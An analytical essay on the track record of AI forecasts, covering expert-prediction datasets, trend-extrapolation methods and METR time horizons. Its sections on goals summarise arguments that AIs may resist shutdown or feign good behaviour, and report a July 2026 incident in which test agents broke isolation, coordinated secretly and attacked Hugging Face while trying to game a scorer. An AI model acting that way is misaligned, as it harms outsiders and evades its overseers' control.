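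The errors in timing are less consistent. Kurzweil's predictions tended to come true late or not at all, but Arrhenius and Wells both placed the danger too far in the future. So the fact that old forecasts often got the timing wrong doesn't show that a feared technology will take longer than forecasters expect.

The sceptics have a point that the successful warnings tended to come after the technology existed. CFCs were already in spray cans when Molina and Rowland began work, and programmers could read the faulty dates in their own code. Of the warnings here about technologies that nobody had yet built, only the one about the atomic bomb has clearly come true, and Szilard had a specific physical process in mind. The warnings about climate weapons, grey goo and Joy's robots are still undecided. We would need many more settled cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out, to say how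 often such warnings are right.

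## How early thinking about AI has fared

Some early claims about AI have now been settled, because people have built part of what early writers speculated about. Those writers made claims about when such machines would arrive, how they would work and what harm they would do, and a writer could be badly wrong about one of these and right about another.

### The dates

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, who appear in this table, were two of the founders of AI research.

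| Forecast | Expected | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a machine fools 30% of questioners for five minutes | about 2000 | about 25 years late |
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | missed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | by 2000 | missed |
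| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI "substantially solved" | within a generation | missed |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | missed |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | open |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: an AI that goes beyond human level | 2005–2020 | missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI | by 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity | 2045 | open |

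Every forecast date for human-level AI that has passed was too early. But until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong, and a forecast of 2100 can't yet be judged too late. The table therefore shows that Good, Minsky and Yudkowsky were too optimistic, but not that forecasters in general were.

Good's record is worse than his famous 1965 sentence suggests. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many old AI forecasts, found that in 1959 Good guessed AI would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that anyone achieved it within a century. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved 15 years later. He deserves some credit for stating his uncertainty, which few others did, but his ranges were too narrow.

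Vinge has been right so far, since the event he predicted did not come before his range began. This wasn't a trivial claim, because Good's last range ended in 2004, but Vinge's range still has four years to run. Whether Kurzweil meets his first deadline may depend on which test people use. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, quote him as saying that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners took one language model for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, well above the rate Turing had asked for. But Kurzweil has a bet on his prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and its rules give each judge two hours with each candidate.

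### Ninety-five predictions

A handful of famous predictions is too few to show whether AI experts have any skill at forecasting AI, so Armstrong and Sotala looked for evidence in a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for MIRI. It held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the forecaster put the chance at 50% if there was one, and the median if the forecast came from a group. Some forecasts were only for superintelligence or for AI slightly below human level, and he used their dates without adjusting them.

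Even before looking at the data, Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting AI. People develop good judgement at tasks they repeat often and that give them quick feedback, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to learn the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is work of a known kind whose length a manager can estimate, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. Forecasters who derive a date for AI from Moore's law are treating AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that these forecasters often didn't show that no new insight was needed.

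The predicted dates for AI in Armstrong and Sotala's study varied so widely that two predictions were often fifty years apart, so most will be wrong by many years whenever AI arrives. About a third put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to make the forecaster's work sound important but too late for anyone to check before the forecaster retires. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that they couldn't tell the experts' predictions from the non-experts', which became the study's best-known finding.

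The comparison of expert and non-expert predictions in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and three others were counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

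Armstrong then redid the comparison with the forecasters sorted by what they worked on.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting it after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers and other AI researchers do differ in their forecasts. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, cut from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and entries collected in a biased way. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 and 16 people respectively, but an 18-year gap is large enough to take seriously.

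The gap doesn't show which group knows more, because people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. AGI researchers would therefore be optimistic even if they learned nothing about dates from their work. AI Impacts (2015) also expects early dates to reach the public more often than late ones, because they make better news. When it compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Someone who reads only the published predictions should therefore add about a decade to their dates.

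Armstrong and Sotala also argued for distrusting new predictions because they looked just like the 15 that had already failed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this comparison misleads. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, half of the failed predictions are ten-year ones, although only a third of all the predictions were, because short predictions run out first. Failed predictions should therefore be shorter on average than the rest. If they aren't, people must have changed what they predict.

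AI Impacts compared old and new predictions and found that those made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, though six from before 1980 were more optimistic. A reasonable person can keep predicting AI the same number of years ahead. Someone who thinks AI has a steady 3% chance of arriving each year will always say it's as likely as not within 23 years, however many years go by without it. So although the finding suggests that forecasters weren't learning from decades of research, it doesn't prove it.

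### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds to computers. The dates they predicted tended to fall around their own seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. If the pattern holds, many forecasts of a singularity reflect the forecaster's hope of escaping death.

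Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, so the data show hardly any clustering. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017), whereas older forecasters should predict much shorter waits if people aim for the end of their own lives.

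This is good evidence against the strict form of the Maes-Garreau law. Many forecasters expect to live to see AI, but a 30-year-old who predicts it in 20 years would expect that whatever the motive for the prediction. The data also don't rule out that Maes was right about her own colleagues, but a short list of people from one university is weak evidence for a general law.

### How bad was the early hype?

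Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and found that optimism about the field peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate that optimism. He was checking the claim, often used to argue that we should discount today's promises, that researchers have promised human-level AI in twenty years ever since the field began.

His best example is a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, which quotes Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot hurrying from office to office when it could barely manage a straight corridor. The quotation shouldn't count against Minsky. His own published forecasts were "within our lifetime" and "within a generation", though the second was still wrong.

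Muehlhauser is perhaps too kind to Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon said people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as handling rough surroundings or dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything, because machines are still best used where their lead is greatest. Simon's point about comparative advantage explains why he didn't expect mass unemployment, but he still predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, and he was wrong.

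Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines of adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. AI Impacts gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Whether or not ChatGPT counts as a machine of adult human intelligence, that forecast was far closer than any Good or Simon made.

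After about 1973 most experts stopped predicting human-level AI at all, so researchers have not always said it was twenty years away. The database contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as checking computer orders. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the top of that boom, to warn one another against promising too much.

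The database is also a poor sample of what AI researchers thought. Of its 65 cleaned-up forecasts, 46 come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser suspects that people in other circles, such as machine learning, would have found quite different forecasts. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data. This caution applies to the corrected results as well as the mistaken one.

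### The machines people expected

Yudkowsky made the best-documented mistake about how advanced AI would arise. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, collects examples from his early work. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute was designing a programming language called Flare, in which it hoped to write a true AI. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he said that a small team would probably have some deep insights and write a program clever enough to reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion. He used a borrowed phrase for this scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement".

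Yudkowsky thought the program might need little computing power. He argued that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with an operating system, and that a small change in design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. When pressed on how big the jump could be, he thought it plausible that the economy would grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little over a week after the machine developed nanotechnology. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", the knowledge a system has to take in.

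So far the evidence has favored Hanson. Language models came from vast amounts of human text and computing power, not from a program that rewrites its own code. Garfinkel notes, however, that Hanson wasn't picturing anything like deep learning either. Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden jump hasn't strictly failed, since it concerns machines that nobody has built yet. But one of the main arguments for it was that a small team could make such an advance unnoticed, and that can't happen if each advance takes a building full of chips.

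Some much older descriptions come closer to what happened. Turing suggested in 1950 building a machine like a child's mind and then teaching it. Good wrote in 1962 that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one could probably then build the equivalent of a baby "at many times the expense", and educate it. This is a fair description of making the same kind of system bigger and training it.

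Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might take a machine in which no single part had a describable job, and he expected such a machine to be very hard to invent. Modern neural networks fit his description well, although they run on ordinary digital chips rather than the new type of computer he had in mind. But these passages were chosen in 2026 with hindsight, and Shannon also expected remarkable advances from hand-written problem-solving programs. Even so, the basement scenario came more than forty years later and was further from the truth, so longer thought about the question didn't necessarily lead to better forecasts.

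Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked the examples because they were bad, and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. His list also includes Yudkowsky's prediction, last revised when he was about 20, that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would by default kill everyone. Garfinkel argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's current near-certainty of disaster more weight than any other informed person's estimate. The researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records never made a big claim. He thinks we should look to people who break new ground for ideas worth taking seriously, and worry less about their exact probabilities.

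Garfinkel later conceded that he should have explained how he chose the examples and that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and confident predictions. He and Ngo disagree less than it seems, since both think Yudkowsky is unusually original and tends to be overconfident. But Garfinkel is right that originality can't settle whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%, which is what people now want to know. Ngo adds that effective altruists have moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the past decade. That shows he is persuasive, but it would be evidence that he is right only if they had reasons for moving other than his persuasiveness.

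### Warnings about goals

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave two quite different warnings. MIRI called his warning about jobs naive. He believed that unless people took countermeasures, automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. MIRI's researcher thought Wiener relied too heavily on one big idea and barely changed his mind as evidence came in. Nearly fifty years after his death in 1964, the crisis hadn't come, though MIRI allowed that it still might.

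Wiener's other warning has held up better. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that if we start a machine we can't effectively interfere with, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, at draughts. Samuel published a reply arguing that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or subsidiary ones that follow from them. His reply is less reassuring than he meant it to be, because the subsidiary intentions might be dangerous.

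Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, without special precautions, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It can't win if someone turns it off, and it can win more often with more computers. Bostrom extended the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), adding that a machine might behave well while it was weak, to avoid being shut down, and stop behaving well once it was strong enough.

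Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged Omohundro's paper much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. This seems right, because his argument assumes a system that pursues a fixed goal single-mindedly and plans far ahead, and engineers may build capable systems that don't work this way.

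By 2023 there were AI systems to compare with some of these warnings. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, looked at the problem of writing down a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would, which MIRI's researchers had often described as hard. Yudkowsky once illustrated it with a wish to get your mother out of a burning building, which a genie grants by throwing her out. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI used the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

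GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, generally did what people meant, and it gave sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett concluded that specifying human values was turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested. He said that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people, and that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cared about them.

In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people approve of, and that the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences. Another critic said that if an AI's ability to answer moral questions solves part of the problem, so does a line of code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger lacks the context and is slower than an AI, whereas a language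 model can judge a plan using the same knowledge it used to make it.

Both sides have a point, because they are judging different claims. The examples of floods and falling mothers were a poor guide to how the first widely used AI systems would fail. Rob Bensinger of MIRI admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected machines to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter for saying that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, a claim that now looks very wrong. But GPT-4's behavior could not show that a much more capable system would act on what it understood. The remaining worry, as one reply put it, is whether today's models, which do in some sense care about our preferences, will still do so when people give them more power and longer tasks. The writer said there would be less reason to worry if nobody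 could trick models into ignoring their rules.

### What the attack on Hugging Face adds

The July 2026 attack is the closest thing yet to a test of that worry. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent account in August. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and hundreds of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

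This resembles Omohundro's chess robot in an important way, because the agents broke in as a means to a narrower goal. As far as METR could tell, they had no grudge against Hugging Face and nobody had told them to attack it. It also fits Wiener's warning, since the test was meant to measure a skill but the agents pursued a high score. The agents did not seem to misunderstand English, which supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it.

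But the agents were in a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what they were supposed to do. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence about how a chess robot or an office assistant would act. Several hundred agents also took no part, which counts against Omohundro's claim about what any such system will do, unless they lacked the chance. The agents could have done everything METR describes without valuing their own survival. And people noticed the attack within days and stopped it, whereas in the betrayal Bostrom described, a machine hides its aims until nobody can stop it.

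The incident therefore confirms that capable agents can seriously harm outsiders while pursuing a trivial goal, a possibility many people had dismissed as science fiction. It provides very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Any answer to that question still has to rely on the arguments and on guesses about how agents will change as they become more capable.

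### What the early lists left out

Good, Vinge, Omohundro and Bostrom wrote mostly about machines that surpass people, but many of the harms AI has caused so far came from less capable machines. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after face-recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry image of the thief. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. People use image generators to make fake sexual pictures of classmates and colleagues, and some people have become dangerously attached to chatbots.

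AI can contribute to fraud, false arrests and fabricated evidence without having goals of its own, so it was logical for lists of the dangers of superintelligence to leave these harms out. But that doesn't help anyone who used the lists to decide what to prepare for. The lists also gave readers little idea that years of these harms would come before the dangers they described.

Other early writers foresaw some of this. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s and was alarmed when people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. He warned about such attachments in a 1976 book. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described how computer systems can discriminate unfairly against particular groups. Both warnings came from people who had studied existing programs and their users.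 In other fields too, the successful warnings tended to come after the technology existed.

### The sceptics' forecasts

Some early sceptics did very well. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a report for the RAND Corporation that the methods of the day, which had programs follow explicit rules, wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the report to be badly informed but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree, and point out that the founders of AI were no more reliable about their own field than a philosopher who had never worked in it, although by any reasonable measure they should have been.

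Dreyfus deserves this favorable assessment only if we read him as generously as Muehlhauser reads Simon. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", and several of these claims are now false if taken literally. But the rest of his report makes it clear that he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s.

Shannon was right too when he wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, "if we ever have to cross" that bridge. So was John Pierce of Bell Labs in 1961, when Minsky bet that an IBM computer of the time could eventually read print faster than a person. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" By the time he died in 2002, ordinary office scanners could read print, but with much better computers than the one Minsky had bet on.

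Sceptics did worse when they predicted what a particular task would require. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence would beat every human at chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Many early optimists had also believed that chess required general intelligence, and concluded that building a good chess program would take them most of the way to building a mind. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19.

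The expert who told Yudkowsky that AI wouldn't resolve 80% of ambiguous pronouns within two years seems to have been right, but language models passed that mark in 2019, less than a year after the deadline, and soon reached about 90%. Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take centuries or millennia, but he no longer defends that estimate.

Steven Pinker's dismissal is harder to score because he gave no date or probability that could prove him wrong, a complaint people usually make about futurists. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He compared it to the jet packs and domed cities of his childhood, and said that processing power isn't "pixie dust" that magically solves every problem. His comparison includes only technologies that failed to arrive, though a child of the same age could also have read about Moon landings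 and pocket telephones, which did. He was right that processing power isn't enough by itself, since language models also needed good algorithms and a great deal of text. But it achieved much more than sceptics such as Aaronson had expected, and someone who accepted Pinker's view in 2008 would have been less prepared for that.

Even people who forecast with short deadlines and know they will be scored have continued to make underestimates of this kind. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, the tournament's forecasters showed no bias across the questions as a whole, but they underestimated how well AI systems would do on benchmarks and overestimated progress in computing power.

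## Methods that extrapolate measured trends

Most AI forecasts rest on someone's impression of the field. Where people have recorded a technology's cost or performance year after year, a forecaster can extend the trend instead. According to research cited in Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), quantitative forecasts of this kind have generally done better than qualitative ones. Anyone can also test the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Kurzweil also extended curves, but he gave no tested estimate of how far off they might be.

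### How well steady trends have held

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. One was the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, and in which cost falls by a steady percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. The other four used annual production, a time lag, or a combination of these ideas.

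Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is a common fault of complex models, which can fit random variation in the data as well as the trend.

Errors grew faster the further ahead the forecasts reached. Nagy and colleagues illustrated this with a forecast for the cost of electricity from home solar panels, using data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030. (These ranges show the typical size of the error, so the true cost could easily fall outside them.)

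The data can't show whether costs fall because time passes or because people make more of the product. Suppose cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year while total production grows at 25%. Production then doubles every 2.8 years, and cost falls by 24% in that time. A fall of 10% a year (Moore's law) and a fall of 24% per doubling of production (Wright's law) both fit perfectly. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which explains why the two laws did about equally well.

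The two laws give different forecasts if production starts to grow faster or slower. Wright's law predicts that progress will speed up after a surge of investment and slow down if investment then falls sharply, while Moore's law predicts the same rate of progress throughout. The difference matters for AI because companies have been increasing their spending on it very quickly and can't do so forever.

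Agreement between the two laws is also weak evidence that a forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction by a similar amount. Even forecasters who accept Wright's law and agree on the learning rate can reach different answers. In *The structure of technological learning*, the projected cost of equipment that makes hydrogen from water depends on whether manufacturers in different regions are assumed to learn from one another.

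### Putting a margin of error on a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large an error to expect. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. In their basic model, y changes every year by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation s:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

Mathematicians call this a random walk with drift. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels 10% more expensive than expected this year, the model predicts that the price will keep falling at the old rate from the new, higher level rather than return to the old trend line.

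Forecasts go wrong in this model for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, and over t years they add up to a variance of s²t. The forecaster also has to estimate μ from m past years, which gives an estimate with a variance of s²/m. Projecting that estimate t years ahead multiplies its variance by t². The variance of the whole forecast is therefore

s²(t + t²/m)

With ten years of data, a forecast 20 years ahead, and s = 0.15 (the figure for solar panels), the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 40) = 1.35, and its square root, the standard error, is about 1.16. Because y is a logarithm, the true cost should lie between 1/3.2 of the forecast and 3.2 times the forecast about two-thirds of the time. Most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the rate, which a longer record reduces. With 33 years of data, the factor falls from 3.2 to 2.3.

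This formula slightly understates the uncertainty, because the forecaster also has to estimate s. The exact version multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 9/7 here and raises the factor from 3.2 to 3.7. A bigger problem is that shocks tend to come in runs, with one bad year making another more likely. In the hindcasts, squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts if shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond's correction for these runs raises the factor to nearly 6, though the correction is only rough for a record as short as ten years.

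Solar panels have become cheaper by about 10% a year, so the trend predicts that their price will fall by a factor of about 7.4 in 20 years. Even if this forecast is wrong by a factor of 3.2, panels will be much cheaper. But a factor of 3.2 equals about 12 years of progress at that rate, so a forecast of when panels will reach a particular price could easily be off by a decade. Transistors got cheaper much faster, with μ = −0.50 and s = 0.24. By the same formula, the error in a 20-year forecast of their cost equals less than four years of progress. Trends are therefore most useful for dating an event when progress is fast compared with the shocks and the record is long.

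Farmer and Lafond checked the method with 6,391 hindcasts reaching up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few technologies had long enough records to test this. Forecasts based on more years of data were more accurate, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable.

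However, their margin of error is probably too narrow for a new technology, because they removed 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no clear improvement over the whole record. One was nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone making a forecast when the first commercial plants opened would not have known to leave it out.

Trend models have beaten experts in a direct comparison. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed what models would have predicted at various past dates for six energy technologies, then compared these forecasts and expert surveys with the actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges were much more likely to contain the true cost. Yet both methods mostly underestimated progress, even though the forecasts reached at most ten years ahead. *How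 reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary of the study by the European Commission's CORDIS, suggests that new climate policies and market changes may be the reason. Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts overestimated progress, so forecasters can't correct for the bias by always moving their dates in the same direction.

### From a curve to an event

Each forecast in these tests was of the same quantity that people had been measuring. A forecast of human-level AI also needs a way to tell which point on the curve corresponds to human-level AI.

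Chess is a rare case in which extrapolating a trend was easy. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in a 1995 textbook. By extending the line, Russell and Norvig correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They were looking only two years ahead, and chess rates people and programs on the same scale. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say nobody has such a scale for progress towards human-level AI. Brundage adds that AI is already far better than people at some things. He also warns against adding up separate successes, because a system that sees well and another that talks well can't necessarily be combined to do a job that requires both.

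People can't measure intelligence, so Ajeya Cotra tried measuring computation instead in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which Karnofsky, for whom Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, defines in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford that much, given falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. Her model treats computing power as a key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains.

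Cotra based her estimates of the computation required on biology. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, a person does about 10²⁴ in the first 32 years (a billion seconds) of life. All the brains in our evolutionary history may have done about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on how much training a neural network comparable to the brain would need, and kept 10% for the possibility that all her estimates were much too low. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that her best-guess model gave a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050, and that 2050 was also her overall median date for transformative AI.

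The trends add much less uncertainty to the forecast than the biology does. Suppose computation halves in price every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years, which is close to what Cotra assumed. The amount of computation developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, then grows about 2.5-fold a year. If an estimate of the requirement is ten times too low, the forecast date is only 2.6 years too early. But raising the requirement from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ delays the date by 43 years, and by more once spending stops growing. We can't narrow that range by studying computer prices.

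Cotra's trends have also needed correcting, because algorithms seem to have improved far faster than she assumed. If their efficiency triples every year, as in one estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues, the training requirement halves in under eight months. A requirement ten billion times larger than anyone could afford would then come within reach in about 13 years instead of 26. Cotra's lowest estimate of the requirement was also too low, since GPT-4 probably took well over 10²⁴ operations to train and did not transform the world. She had expected this and gave that estimate a weight of only 5%.

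In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date from 2050, her estimate two years earlier, to 2040, partly because she thought AI that could automate AI research might be enough to transform the world, even if it couldn't do everything people do. That argument is sensible, but it is about what counts as the event. The date moved largely because her judgement changed, which is awkward for a method meant to rely on measurement.

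Some critics suspect that judgement determined the forecast date from the start. The writer Charles Platt observed that people tend to predict that AI will arrive in about 30 years. *Bio Anchors*, a copy of a text from Scott Alexander's blog, asks whether a 2020 report that predicts AI for 2052 is another example. With this many adjustable inputs, a model's author could certainly end up with a date that already seemed reasonable. Still, readers can change an input they disagree with and see how the date changes, which they can't do with a hunch.

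Yudkowsky made a more fundamental objection in 2021. He thinks the amount of computation evolution or a brain uses is no guide to how much an engineer will need, since the engineer will work in a different way. If he is right, Cotra's model is not a sound basis for a forecast, however precise its estimates. Hans Moravec had compared computing power to the brain's in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010.

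Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defends the model as a way to set bounds. For that purpose, it needs only to show that some dates are hard to justify. Someone who is sure that AI is centuries away has to explain why it would take more computation than all of evolution, or why computers will stop improving long before they can supply that much. This is a reasonable challenge to Aaronson's old guess of centuries or millennia. But the upper bound holds only if the trends continue through more than fifty doublings, and physical limits on chips could stop them earlier.

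### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon measure tracks what AI can do, which is closer to what people want to know than how much computation goes into it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

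A 50% success rate is too low for most work, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability goes up. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon is 1/99 of its 50% horizon on the type of curve METR fits. Such a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of less than ten minutes.

By METR's figures, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. This is very fast progress by the standards of Farmer and Lafond's data, but the estimated speed depends on the trend's start date. In its 2025 paper, METR used models going back to 2019 and found that the horizon doubled about every 207 days. In January 2026 METR published version 1.1 of the measure, with a revised set of tasks. Under this version, the doubling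 time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

If progress continued from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) at these dates:

| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (2025 paper) | 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |
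| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

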